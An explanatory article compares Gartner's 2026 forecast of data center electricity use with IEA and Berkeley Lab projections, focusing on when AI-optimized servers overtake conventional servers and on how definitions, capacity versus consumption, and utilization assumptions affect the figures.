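# The shift from conventional to AI-optimized servers in Gartner's 2026 data center power forecast

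## What Gartner forecast and how to read the figures

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Websites, company databases, video streaming and AI chatbots run in data centers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that data centers used around 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. A terawatt-hour is one billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 80,000 American households use in a year.

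Gartner is an American research firm that sells forecasts and advice to executives and technology companies. On 10 June 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that the world's data centers would use 565 TWh in 2026, 26% more than in 2025, and that AI-optimized servers would account for 31% of the total. It also forecast that these servers would overtake conventional ones in electricity use in 2027. Only paying clients get the full forecast. The public press release contains a single table, with no description of the method or definitions of the rows, so interpreting the figures requires some help from other documents.

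### The equipment in a data center

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. A conventional server uses central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that also run laptops. What Gartner calls an AI-optimized server usually also has accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, which suits AI models. Some accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for drawing images. Others are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), such as the chips Google designs for its AI work.

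Gartner did not define "AI-optimized server" in the June release. The closest thing to a public definition is a row label in a September 2025 forecast of AI spending, where Gartner (2025) followed the term with "GPU and Non-GPU AI Accelerators". A month later, Gartner (2025) listed GPUs, ASICs and other accelerators "designed for large-scale AI processing" in a forecast for rented AI computing. Both suggest that a server counts as AI-optimized if it has an accelerator and as conventional if it doesn't.

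At least one kind of server is hard to classify with this test. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, counts some AI servers that have no accelerator. These machines have two CPUs, like many conventional servers, but use more electricity because they have much more memory and networking capacity. Gartner has not said publicly which row includes them. This probably matters little for the headline result, since Smith and colleagues attribute most of the growth in electricity use to servers with accelerators.

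The IEA estimates that servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center. Storage systems use about 5%, and network switches and routers use up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% in efficient hyperscale (very large) data centers to over 30% in less efficient ones that companies run for themselves. Backup batteries and generators, lighting and office equipment make up the rest.

### The table

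Gartner divides all of this into three rows.

| Segment | 2025 (TWh) | 2026 (TWh) | 2027 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| AI-optimized servers | 95 | 175 | 258 | 83.6% | 84.2% | 47.8% |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 | 10.5% | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| All data centers | 447 | 565 | 702 | 15.5% | 26.4% | 24.1% |

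Growth means the change from the previous year. Small mismatches come from rounding. For example, the three rows for 2027 add up to 701 TWh, but the listed total is 702, and a rise from 193 to 195 is 1.0%, but the table lists 1.2%.

Gartner's table omits 2024, but that year's figures can be calculated from the 2025 growth rates. If electricity use by AI-optimized servers grew by 83.6% to 95 TWh in 2025, it was about 52 TWh in 2024. The same calculation gives about 191 TWh for conventional servers, 144 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure, and 387 TWh in total. The IEA's estimate of the 2024 total is 7% higher, at 415 TWh. Gartner's 2025 figures are also estimates, even though the year is over, because nobody meters all the world's data centers. The IEA warns of "substantial uncertainty" about both their current and future consumption.

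### A smaller share of a larger total

Gartner published the 31% share for 2026 in the June release and the 21% share for 2025 in an earlier forecast (Gartner, 2025). The other percentages come from dividing each row of the table by the total.

| Share of all data center electricity | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| AI-optimized servers | 21% | 31% | 37% |
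| Cooling and other infrastructure | 36% | 35% | 35% |

Gartner expects conventional servers to use slightly more electricity in 2027 than in 2025, an increase of 7 TWh to 200 TWh. Their share in the first row falls only because total consumption grows by more than half. If the total stayed at its 2025 level of 447 TWh, their share would rise to 45%. The forecast therefore doesn't show electricity moving from conventional servers to AI. Nearly all of the increase for AI-optimized servers is new consumption, which requires additional electricity generation and delivery.

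The yearly increases show this more clearly than the shares do. Gartner forecasts that data centers will use 118 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, with AI-optimized servers accounting for 80 TWh of the increase, cooling and other infrastructure for 36 TWh, and conventional servers for 2 TWh. In 2027 the increase is 137 TWh, with 83 TWh from AI-optimized servers, 48 TWh from cooling and other infrastructure, and 5 TWh from conventional servers (the parts sum to 136 TWh because of rounding). Growth in AI-optimized servers' electricity use slows from 84% in 2026 to 48% in 2027 because the base is larger, but the amount they add hardly changes.

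Gartner forecasts that AI-optimized servers will use more electricity than conventional servers for the first time in 2027, at 258 TWh against 200 TWh. They would then account for 56% of the electricity used by servers, but only 37% of the electricity used by data centers. The title of Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) overstates the forecast. Gartner compared AI-optimized servers only with conventional servers, not with conventional hardware in general, which would include storage and networking equipment.

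The same article also wrongly states that cooling systems will use 195 TWh in 2026, which is a common mistake. Gartner labels that row "Cooling and other Infrastructure". Since the three rows add up to all data center electricity, this one must include everything Gartner does not assign to servers, presumably including storage, networking equipment and losses in power supply. Cooling alone must therefore use less than 195 TWh, but Gartner has not published how much less. The 2026 column also lists 195 for conventional servers, which makes the two rows easier to confuse.

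### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

The headline of Gartner's American release forecast that data center electricity consumption would grow 26% in 2026. In the Australian release a day later, Gartner (2026) led with 27% growth in electricity "demand". The percentages differ because they measure different quantities.

The 26% refers to the electricity that data centers use over a year, measured in terawatt-hours. The 27% refers to the rate at which they draw electricity at a given moment, or could draw it, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one million kilowatts. Gartner forecasts that the gigawatt figure will rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030.

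To get from a rate to an amount, one multiplies by time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a load of 132 GW that ran without a break all year would use

132 GW × 8,760 hours = 1,156,320 gigawatt-hours, or about 1,156 TWh.

Gartner's forecast for 2026 is 565 TWh, about half of that. The proportion is similar for 2025 and 2030. For 2025, a constant draw of 104 GW would total 911 TWh over the year, and Gartner's figure is 447 TWh, or 49%. For 2030, a constant 290 GW would total 2,540 TWh, and Gartner expects "over 1,200TWh", or at least 47%. The 565 TWh forecast for 2026, spread evenly over the year, is an average draw of 64 or 65 GW.

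Since 132 GW cannot be average use, it looks like capacity, meaning either what the electrical systems of the world's data centers could supply or what their operators have asked the grid for. Gartner calls the figure "power demand" in its public releases and does not spell this out, but the client report behind them is titled *Forecast: Data Centre Power Capacity and Consumption*, which lists the two separately. The ratio also fits, since Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only around 50% of their grid connection capacity because operators keep a large reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. They add that this percentage is poorly documented and that the industry is trying to use more of its capacity.

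Gartner has not said which kind of capacity it means, though. Smith and colleagues distinguish the computing load a facility's power systems can serve from the grid connection its operator requests, which also has to cover cooling and a safety margin. If the 132 GW covers only computing equipment, the share in use is lower than 49%, because part of the 565 TWh goes to cooling. Tom's Hardware also took the gigawatts to be peak capacity, but described it as capacity still to be built, permitted and connected. That cannot be right for all of it, because the figure for 2025 is already 104 GW.

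Other forecasters label these quantities more clearly. The data file for the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) lists installed capacity, electricity consumption and load factor (average use as a share of the maximum) separately. Gartner's terawatt-hour figures are safest to use for the electricity data centers consume, and its gigawatt figures for the capacity they need. Gartner's 31% share for AI-optimized servers applies to the terawatt-hours. Taking 31% of 132 GW would give about 41 GW, but that is not a Gartner figure, and it would be correct only if AI-optimized servers used the same fraction of their capacity as everything else does.

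### The sum behind such a forecast

Gartner has not published its method. Any forecast that separates types of server needs some version of the following sum, however, which Smith and colleagues set out for the United States:

electricity used by servers = installed base × average power per server × hours in the year

The installed base is all the servers running at a given time, regardless of when they were bought. New purchases add to it and retirements reduce it, so a single year's sales are a poor guide to electricity consumption. A server switched on in July also runs for only half of that calendar year, but for all of the next.

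Average power takes more work. Manufacturers publish a rated power for each server, the most it can draw, but servers rarely draw that much. What they draw depends on utilization: a server's average computing load over a year as a share of its maximum. Smith and colleagues weight the power a server draws while working by its utilization, and the power it draws while idle by the remainder:

average power = working power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

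A server that draws 8 kilowatts while working and 2 kilowatts while idle would average 6.8 kilowatts at 80% utilization, the rate Smith and colleagues assume for servers that train AI models. At 20%, the rate they assume by 2030 for servers that run finished models for users, it would average 3.2 kilowatts, less than half as much. They say there is little verifiable data on which to base the 20% figure.

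In the last step, Smith and colleagues add the electricity used by storage and networking equipment, which they calculate separately, to that used by servers. They then multiply the sum by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its servers, storage and networking equipment. At a PUE of 1.3, every kilowatt-hour that this equipment uses comes with another 0.3 for cooling, power losses and other overhead. Gartner's table has no separate row for storage and networking equipment, so readers cannot calculate a PUE from it.

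Gartner's forecast of 175 TWh for AI-optimized servers in 2026, divided by 8,760 hours, is an average draw of 20 GW. Ten million servers averaging 2 kW each would use that much, as would five million averaging 4 kW. Gartner has released neither the number of servers nor their average power, so outsiders can compare its total with other totals but cannot tell whether a difference comes from the server count or the power per server.

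## Gartner's case: AI servers overtake conventional servers in 2027

Gartner's June release contains little of the reasoning behind its figures. Some appears in its analysts' remarks and some in its server spending forecasts, which are more frequent and detailed than its electricity forecasts.

### Demand for AI computing

Gartner analyst Linglan Wang attributes the growth to "surging demand for compute-intensive AI workloads". When Gartner published its previous electricity forecast in November 2025, Wang said that conventional servers and supporting equipment also added to the total, but that AI-optimized servers were "fueling the increase". In that forecast, AI-optimized servers accounted for 64% of the growth between 2025 and 2030. Conventional servers, cooling and other infrastructure accounted for the other 36%, though some of that cooling and infrastructure supports AI servers.

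The demand comes from both training models and inference, or running finished models for users. John-David Lovelock, Gartner's chief of research, said in November 2026 that inference had grown faster than expected while training needed more and more computing (Shepherd, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year*). In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that customers who rent AI computing would spend $23.3 billion on inference in 2026 and $19 billion on training. Companies train models periodically, but a model inside a product has to respond around the clock.

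However, inference servers can be in service around the clock without running at full load. If their utilization is much lower than that of training servers, as Smith and colleagues assume, a shift towards inference could increase the number of AI servers while reducing the average electricity use per server.

Cloud companies are also expanding "in anticipation of the workloads" that AI models and agents will create, Gartner (2026) said in May. This makes the forecast for 2027 safer, since much of the equipment is already on order or in place, but the forecast for 2030 riskier. In October, Gartner (2026) warned that if AI companies keep investing at their current pace, owners of AI infrastructure might have to write down over $3.5 trillion of it by the end of 2030. They would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investment and financing costs and earn a 12%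 return. If revenue falls short, some servers will sit idle and others will never be bought.

### Where the money goes

Gartner has not publicly explained why it expects conventional servers to use so little additional electricity, but its spending forecasts offer some indirect support. In July 2025, it expected spending on AI-optimized servers to be three times that on traditional servers by 2027 (Gartner, 2025). In November 2026, it forecast AI-optimized server spending to rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027.

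Gartner's October forecast covers "data center systems", a wider category that includes both kinds of server. Gartner expects spending in this category to be $879 billion in 2026 and $1,366 billion in 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*). If the category includes all AI-optimized servers, subtracting spending on them leaves about $351 billion for everything else in 2026 and $409 billion in 2027. AI-optimized servers would then account for 88% of the category's growth.

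The remainder still grows by 16%, but the market for conventional servers could be flat. The remainder also includes storage and networking equipment, and prices are rising steeply. Memory prices more than doubled in the year to October, Gibson reported, and Gartner expects the effect on hardware prices to last through 2027. Buyers could spend 16% more and get few additional machines.

In 2023, spending on servers rose by 9.5% even though shipments fell by 14.5%, according to O'Connell, Tian and colleagues (2024) in *Forecast Analysis*, a Gartner report with a public abstract. They expected total server shipments to grow by only 2.7% a year from 2022 to 2027, and the largest cloud companies to replace a fifth of their general-purpose servers in 2024. Replacements do not add to the number of servers in use, so a company can buy many conventional servers without using much more electricity.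 This fits Gartner's flat row for conventional servers, but the shipment forecast is almost three years old and does not directly cover power use.

### More dollars than terawatt-hours

The June electricity forecast may already be out of date. It draws on a first-quarter client report, as Gartner noted in the Australian release, and Gartner has repeatedly raised its spending forecasts since then. In February, Gartner (2026) expected spending on data center systems to grow by 31.7% in 2026. By July, Gartner (2026) expected 62.5%, and by October 73.8%. Gartner now forecasts $527.6 billion in spending on AI-optimized servers in 2026, 60% more than the $330 billion it expected in September 2025.

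Gartner has said that server costs could reach three times their 2024 level, according to *European IT spending set for 9.9% surge in 2027* (Kelly, 2026). It would be a mistake to raise the electricity figures in proportion, because higher memory prices do not increase a server's electricity use.

Still, the two sets of forecasts are hard to reconcile. In June, Gartner forecast that electricity use by AI-optimized servers would rise by 80 TWh in 2026 and by another 83 TWh in 2027. In November, it forecast that spending on these servers would grow by 81% from 2026 to 2027. If a dollar bought as much hardware in 2027 as in 2026, the second increase in electricity use should be much larger than the first, even allowing for the fact that servers bought late in a year use most of their electricity in the next. Higher prices, more efficient chips or servers waiting for a power connection could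 explain the difference, or the June figure for 2027 may be too low. Gartner's public figures don't show which explanation is right, but they give little reason to think that weak demand will delay the crossover.

### Power as the limit

Limited power supply could still delay this shift. Wang said in June that "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability", and according to the release, grids will be unable to meet the needs of future construction. In November 2024, Gartner (2024) had already predicted that a lack of power would constrain 40% of existing AI data centers by 2027. Its analyst Bob Johnson expected shortages to limit new data centers from 2026, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

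This part of the argument is in tension with the forecast, because data centers cannot consume electricity that they cannot get. The figure of 258 TWh for AI-optimized servers in 2027 may assume ample power, in which case actual consumption will be lower, or it may be what Gartner expects after excluding projects that will not get power in time. Tom's Hardware reported that the forecast accounts for parts shortages, delayed and cancelled projects, and geopolitical disruption. That suggests the second reading, though the June release mentions none of these factors.

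AI-optimized servers could still overtake conventional servers in 2027 if their electricity use grew somewhat more slowly than Gartner forecasts. To pass 200 TWh that year, their use has to grow by an average of about 45% a year from its 2025 level, and Gartner forecasts about 65%. Growth of 30% a year would delay the crossover only until 2028, provided that conventional servers' use keeps growing as slowly as Gartner expects.

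### How the forecast has changed

Gartner has published at least three forecasts of the electricity that AI-optimized servers will use. Dashes mark figures that its releases do not state.

| Forecast published | All data centers, 2025 (TWh) | AI-optimized servers, 2025 (TWh) | AI-optimized servers, 2027 (TWh) | All data centers, 2030 (TWh) | AI-optimized servers, 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
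| November 2024 | – | – | 500 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 448 | 93 | – | 980 | 432 |
| June 2026 | 447 | 95 | 258 | over 1,200 | – |

Gartner's 2026 forecast for AI-optimized servers in 2027 is about half the 500 TWh it gave in 2024, probably because the two numbers measure different things. In 2024, Gartner described the 500 TWh as the power needed to run "incremental AI-optimized servers" and said it was 2.6 times the 2023 level, which puts 2023 at about 192 TWh. But the June 2026 table implies only about 52 TWh for 2024 and forecasts 175 TWh for 2026.

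The 2024 release labels its chart as showing the consumption of "AI Data Centers", so the figure may include cooling and other equipment. That alone can't explain the gap. Even if the servers had used as much in 2023 as the 52 TWh given for 2024, the other equipment would have had to use 140 TWh, nearly three times as much as the servers. Gartner may have counted a broader group of servers, or it may since have cut its estimate of past consumption by more than 70%, but the public releases don't give the reason.

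Gartner's forecast of total consumption fell from 500 to 258 TWh, but its forecast growth rate rose. The 2024 forecast had consumption rising 2.6-fold in the four years to 2027, and the June 2026 forecast has it rising fivefold in three years. The lower total therefore probably doesn't mean that Gartner has become less bullish about AI.

The forecasts of November 2025 and June 2026 are much easier to compare, because their figures for 2025 nearly match. Gartner raised its 2030 total by at least 22% between them, but it is unclear whether it also brought the crossover forward. In the November forecast, AI-optimized servers go from 93 TWh in 2025 to 432 TWh in 2030. If their use grew at a constant percentage rate, they would use about 172 TWh in 2027 and overtake conventional servers in 2028. If it grew by the same number of terawatt-hours each year, they would use about 229 TWh in 2027 and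 overtake conventional servers that year. The June forecast for 2027 is 258 TWh, higher than either estimate.

Gartner's spending forecasts have a longer public record, and those that can be compared have mostly been too low. In October 2024, Gartner (2024) expected sales of all servers to reach $332 billion by 2028. It now expects buyers to spend far more than that on AI-optimized servers alone in 2026. Its latest revision, in the third quarter of 2026, was larger still and raised the forecast of data center systems spending in 2030 by 58%, to $2.16 trillion, according to Software Strategies Blog.

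Gartner changed its 2030 figure this much in one quarter, so it does not know the figure with any precision, and its electricity total for 2030 deserves similar caution. The 2027 crossover is more reliable because it is closer and leaves some margin for error. The close match between the two estimates for 2025 is weaker evidence than it might seem, since both come from Gartner.

Gartner does not appear to have published a newer electricity forecast by early December 2026. The figures it released around its Barcelona conference in November were about spending. It had promised more on data center power at conferences in London in November, in Tokyo at the start of December and in Las Vegas on 8–10 December. In 2025 it published its electricity forecast during the London conference, but no new forecast seems to have followed this year's.

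### "Close to half" by 2030

Tom's Hardware reported in July that Gartner expects AI-optimized servers to account for "close to half" of data center electricity by 2030. The June release does not include that figure. The closest public figure is 44% (432 of 980 TWh), from the November 2025 forecast. The introduction to a Thai edition of that Gartner release rounds it up to "nearly half", which may be the source of the phrase. Tom's Hardware might instead have seen a newer figure, since its article includes other details missing from the June release.

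The claim is still plausible. If AI-optimized servers kept adding 83 TWh a year after 2027, they would use about 507 TWh in 2030, or 42% of 1,200 TWh. To reach 48%, they would have to add about 106 TWh a year. Until Gartner publishes a new share, 44% is the figure to cite, along with its date.

### What only clients can check

Gartner explained in July that its spending forecasts start from the sales of more than a thousand vendors. It has not published a similar explanation of how it estimates electricity use from sales, and a modest error in the assumed number of servers or their average power could change the total for AI-optimized servers by tens of terawatt-hours.

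The boundary between the two kinds of server is also uncertain. Gartner uses the term "AI-optimized server" in both its spending and its electricity forecasts, but it has not said publicly whether the definition is the same in each. If the electricity forecast uses a narrower definition, its conventional row includes some of the servers counted in the $527.6 billion of spending. Gartner's clients can presumably check this, but other readers can only compare its results with forecasts whose methods are published in more detail.

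## The International Energy Agency's case: conventional computing keeps growing too

The IEA publishes its method, so its forecast is easier to check than Gartner's. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, released in April 2026, the IEA estimated that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 945 TWh for 2030, which it usually rounds to 950. Gartner's estimate for 2025 is lower, at 447 TWh, but its projection for 2030 is much higher, at over 1,200 TWh.

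### The April 2026 projection

The IEA divides this electricity between conventional data centers and AI-focused ones, which it describes as having large numbers of servers with accelerators. It estimates that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and expects them to use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That leaves about 480 TWh for conventional data centers. *Powering the Digital Economy*, an IEA presentation from June (Kauf, 2026), put the growth of conventional data centers at 40% from 2025 to 2030.

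If conventional data centers use 480 TWh in 2030, 40% more than in 2025, then they used about 343 TWh in 2025 and AI-focused ones used the remaining 142 TWh.

| IEA Base Case | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | about 142 | about 465 | 27% |
| Conventional data centers | about 343 | about 480 | 7% |
| All data centers | 485 | 945 | 14% |

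The 2025 split is approximate because the IEA rounds its growth figures. If AI-focused data centers exactly tripled, they would have used 155 TWh in 2025 and conventional ones 330 TWh.

The IEA therefore projects that AI-focused data centers will use 15 TWh less electricity than conventional ones in 2030. If each group kept growing at its projected rate, the AI-focused group would be ahead in 2031. The 2030 gap is small for a projection this uncertain, so the IEA's figures are compatible with a crossover in 2030 or even slightly earlier, but they are hard to reconcile with one in 2027.

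### Why the IEA expects a slower shift

The IEA's first reason is that shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections limit how many AI servers can start running in the next few years. The agency acknowledges that booming investment and growing lists of planned projects "would appear to point to an upward revision", but it kept its central projection almost unchanged from a year earlier.

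In that projection, yearly accelerator shipments rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rises faster because each year's new servers add to those already installed.

The second reason is that people and companies keep using more of the other services that run in data centers. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) quotes the IEA's April 2025 report as calling AI the most important driver, "alongside growing demand for other digital services". The 2026 report also refers to rising demand for "a broad range of server classes". The IEA argues this point much more briefly than the one about supply.

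The IEA bases its projection for conventional servers mainly on forecasts of server shipments. Its central source is a 2024 forecast from the market research firm IDC that runs to 2028, which the IEA checks against newer data from other firms. It then estimates electricity use with essentially the same calculation as Smith and colleagues, taking its assumptions about server lifetimes, power and utilization from Berkeley Lab's 2024 estimates for the United States.

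So if IDC was too optimistic about conventional servers in 2024, before memory prices soared, the IEA may be too. Any agreement between the IEA and Berkeley Lab is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

### The April 2025 model

The IEA stated the same view a year earlier, in *Energy demand from AI*, but divided the electricity use by type of server. In its central projection, the Base Case, the IEA expected electricity use to grow by 30% a year for servers with accelerators and 9% a year for conventional servers. Accelerated servers account for almost half of the projected increase in data center electricity use from 2024 to 2030, conventional servers for around 20%, cooling and other infrastructure for another 20%, and storage and networking equipment for around 10%.

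Three other cases vary the assumptions:

- The Lift-Off Case assumes faster adoption of AI, fewer supply problems and more freedom over where to build data centers and how to power them.
- The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for digital services as the Base Case, but better software, hardware and buildings, so that meeting it takes less electricity.
- The Headwinds Case assumes slower adoption of AI, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains. The number of machines stops growing after 2030, and efficiency gains offset most of the effect of using them harder.

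The IEA kept these cases in 2026 but changed some of the numbers.

| Case | 2030, April 2026 report (TWh) | 2035, April 2025 report (TWh) | 2035, April 2026 report (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | over 1,700 | 1,637 |
| Base | 945 | about 1,200 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 868 | about 970 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 833 | about 700 | 942 |

The biggest change for 2030 is in the Lift-Off Case. In 2025 the IEA projected that consumption in this case would triple by 2030, which would be roughly 1,250 TWh. It now projects 1,008 TWh, only 7% more than in the Base Case, because it thinks bottlenecks have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely. It still thinks consumption could be higher than expected after 2030.

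The Headwinds Case total for 2035 also rose, from about 700 to 942 TWh, although the IEA describes the case as "largely unchanged". Elsewhere in the same 2026 report, the IEA still gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035, which matches the old cases better than the new table. It calls all its 2035 figures exploratory.

The High Efficiency Case is more relevant to conventional computing than its description suggests. In this scenario, enterprise data centers, which companies run for their own use, consume 107 TWh in 2030, compared with 213 TWh in the Base Case. Hyperscale and colocation data centers (colocation centers rent out space or computing) consume slightly more than in the Base Case. All of the net saving therefore comes from enterprise sites. This looks like work moving from inefficient company server rooms to larger facilities.

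The IEA's 2025 and 2026 reports make similar forecasts for electricity demand from AI-optimized data centers. According to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, the 2025 report projected that this demand would more than quadruple by 2030. The 2026 report projects that it will triple by then, but from a later starting point. Demand grew 50% in 2025, so tripling by 2030 would bring it to 4.5 times the 2024 level.

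The April figures used here may no longer be the IEA's latest. The IEA builds its data center projections into the scenarios of its *World Energy Outlook* series, and *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which includes the chapter *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), came out on 19 November.

### Counting buildings and counting servers

Gartner's estimate of 95 TWh in 2025 covers AI-optimized servers, while the IEA's figure of roughly 142 TWh for AI-focused data centers also includes cooling, storage, networking and power losses. The IEA divides all data center electricity into AI-focused and conventional parts, with no separate category for other equipment.

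The simplest way to compare the two is to divide Gartner's third row, cooling and other infrastructure, between conventional and AI-optimized servers in proportion to the electricity each uses.

| 2025 (TWh) | Gartner, as published | Gartner, third row shared out | IEA, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 147 | about 142 |
| Conventional | 193 | 300 | about 343 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | – | – |
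| All data centers | 447 | 447 | 485 |

Most of the difference over AI disappears, leaving mainly a disagreement about how much electricity conventional computing uses. The proportional split is crude and probably assigns too much to AI, since many AI servers are in hyperscale data centers with efficient cooling. The IEA puts average PUE in 2025 at 1.13 for hyperscale sites and 1.89 for enterprise sites.

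The IEA expects many data centers to be hybrids, with some space for AI equipment and some for traditional computing. If it classifies whole buildings, it counts a conventional server in an AI-focused data center as AI and an accelerator in an ordinary data center as conventional. This could put a lot of electricity use in the wrong category.

The IEA may not sort whole buildings, however. Its text refers to AI-focused data centers, but the chart showing the split is labeled "Server type", and its model has categories for hyperscale, colocation and enterprise buildings but none for AI. It may have divided the electricity by server type and then added each type's share of cooling and other equipment. The figures include cooling either way.

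The April 2025 model avoids this problem because it counts servers directly. One can estimate how much electricity each type of server used in 2024 from the growth rates and shares of the increase in the IEA's summary. Conventional servers account for around 20% of the 530 TWh increase from 2024 to 2030, or 106 TWh. Growth of 9% a year for six years multiplies consumption by 1.68, so they must have used about 157 TWh in 2024. The same calculation for accelerated servers, taking "almost half" of the increase to mean 47%, gives about 65 TWh.

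| Servers only (TWh) | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, IEA (April 2025) | about 157 | about 203 | about 263 |
| Conventional, Gartner (June 2026) | 191 | 200 | – |
| Accelerated, IEA (April 2025) | about 65 | about 143 | about 314 |
| AI-optimized, Gartner (June 2026) | 52 | 258 | – |

The IEA figures in this table could easily be off by 10%, because the published shares are rounded. The IEA's model has AI catching up with conventional computing in about 2029 when only servers are counted. Its 2026 projection, which includes all the other equipment, has AI still slightly behind in 2030. The IEA's total for 2030 is the same in both reports, so the different way of counting probably explains the later date. Conventional servers tend to need more storage and to sit in buildings with less efficient cooling, which raises their total when other equipment is included.

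The forecasts therefore disagree about the crossover date by about two years (2027 versus 2029), not the four years suggested by comparing the 2026 publications.

### What the definitions cannot explain

The IEA projects much faster growth in conventional computing than Gartner does. Its projections show growth of about 7% a year with cooling and other equipment included, and 9% a year for servers alone. Gartner forecasts that conventional servers will grow by 1.2% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2027.

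Dividing Gartner's third row between conventional and AI-optimized servers does not close this gap. Conventional computing would grow from 300 TWh in 2025 to 307 TWh in 2027, or only about 1% a year. For it to grow by 7% a year, cooling and other equipment would have to use about 30% more electricity in 2027 than in 2025 for each unit used by conventional servers. That is very unlikely, because the IEA expects data centers to become more efficient, with average PUE falling from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030.

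A smaller difference in definition could explain a little of the gap. The IEA defines a conventional server as one that relies solely on CPUs, so it counts AI servers without accelerators as conventional. If Gartner counts them as AI-optimized, some of the growth that the IEA assigns to conventional servers is in Gartner's AI row. But these servers would have to use a great deal of electricity to account for a gap this large.

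The two organizations also disagree about how much electricity use grew in 2025. The IEA's figures imply that conventional data centers used 5% to 7% more than in 2024, while Gartner estimates growth of 0.9% for conventional servers. For AI, the IEA estimates growth of 50% and Gartner 84%. Better measurements of 2025 electricity use could settle part of this disagreement, but data center operators would have to publish them.

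The growth of conventional servers hardly affects Gartner's crossover date. If their electricity use grew by 9% a year from Gartner's 193 TWh in 2025, it would reach 229 TWh in 2027, still less than the 258 TWh for AI-optimized servers. It would need to grow by almost 16% a year to stay ahead, far more than the IEA expects.

The date depends much more on how fast AI servers grow. The IEA and Gartner expect conventional servers to use nearly the same amount of electricity in 2027, about 203 and 200 TWh, but Gartner's figure for AI servers is 80% higher than the one implied by the IEA's 2025 model. Part of that gap may exist because Gartner's forecast is 14 months newer and companies have greatly increased their AI spending since the IEA's. But the IEA had seen much of that increase by April 2026 and still left its Base Case for 2030 unchanged. Gartner's 2030 total of over 1,200 TWh is at least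 19% higher than even the IEA's Lift-Off Case.

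## Berkeley Lab's case: counting equipment shows AI servers dominating in the United States

Gartner and the IEA disagree most about how fast AI servers' electricity use is growing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the server counts and power figures that are missing from Gartner's public releases. In their June 2026 report, Smith and colleagues explain the assumptions they use to convert chip counts into electricity use. Their results cover only the United States, so they cannot confirm a worldwide forecast, but most of their assumptions about servers would apply anywhere.

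### From chips shipped to servers running

Smith and colleagues start with IDC's counts and forecasts of manufacturers' shipments. In 2024, US buyers received just over seven million accelerators, of which 73% were GPUs and 27% were custom chips (ASICs). IDC forecasts 19 million for 2030.

To estimate how many servers these chips fill, Smith and colleagues divide the GPUs among servers that hold two, four or eight. For custom chips, they assume an average of six per server, falling to five from 2026. Nvidia now sells many of its GPUs in racks of 72, and each rack counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each. By this count, companies shipped over 1.5 million accelerated servers to the United States in 2024 and will ship 4.4 million in 2030.

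Smith and colleagues calculate the installed base from shipments by assuming that an accelerated server lasts five years, so servers shipped in 2025 retire in 2030. They estimate that 4.2 million accelerated servers were running in 2024. They project that the United States will have nearly 19 million AI servers by 2030, almost 40% of all its servers.

### From rated power to average power

Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power with the formula given earlier, which weights working power by utilization and idle power by the remainder. They express both as fractions of the server's rated power, setting idle power at 20% and working power at 70%. The 70% figure comes from the previous edition, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025).

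A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, a common AI machine in 2023 and 2024, has a rated power of 10.2 kW. Its working power is therefore 7.14 kW and its idle power 2.04 kW. Training and inference then give very different averages:

training, at 80% utilization: 7.14 × 0.8 + 2.04 × 0.2 = 6.12 kW

inference, at 20% utilization: 7.14 × 0.2 + 2.04 × 0.8 = 3.06 kW

Over a year, the machine would use about 54 megawatt-hours if it trained models and 27 if it served users. Multiplying its rated power by the hours in a year would give 89.

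Smith and colleagues assume such low utilization for inference because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours, and many of those servers are lightly used the rest of the time. The previous edition assumed 40%, at which the same server would average 4.08 kW. Several industry experts told the laboratory that this was too high, and the new assumption cuts the estimated average power of an inference server by a quarter.

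At 20% utilization, idle power accounts for 1.63 of the 3.06 kW, so on these assumptions more than half of an inference server's electricity goes to keeping it ready for work.

### Results for 2030

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, and project 649 TWh for 2030 in their central projection, the Reference Case. They expect consumption to grow 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, and 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. Gartner's worldwide growth rates for the same two years are lower, at 15.5% and 26.4%.

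The headline of Marshall's *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026) understates the increase in consumption, which more than triples from 2024 to 2030. Data centers' share of US electricity rises less, by a factor of about 2.5, from 4.7% to 11.8%.

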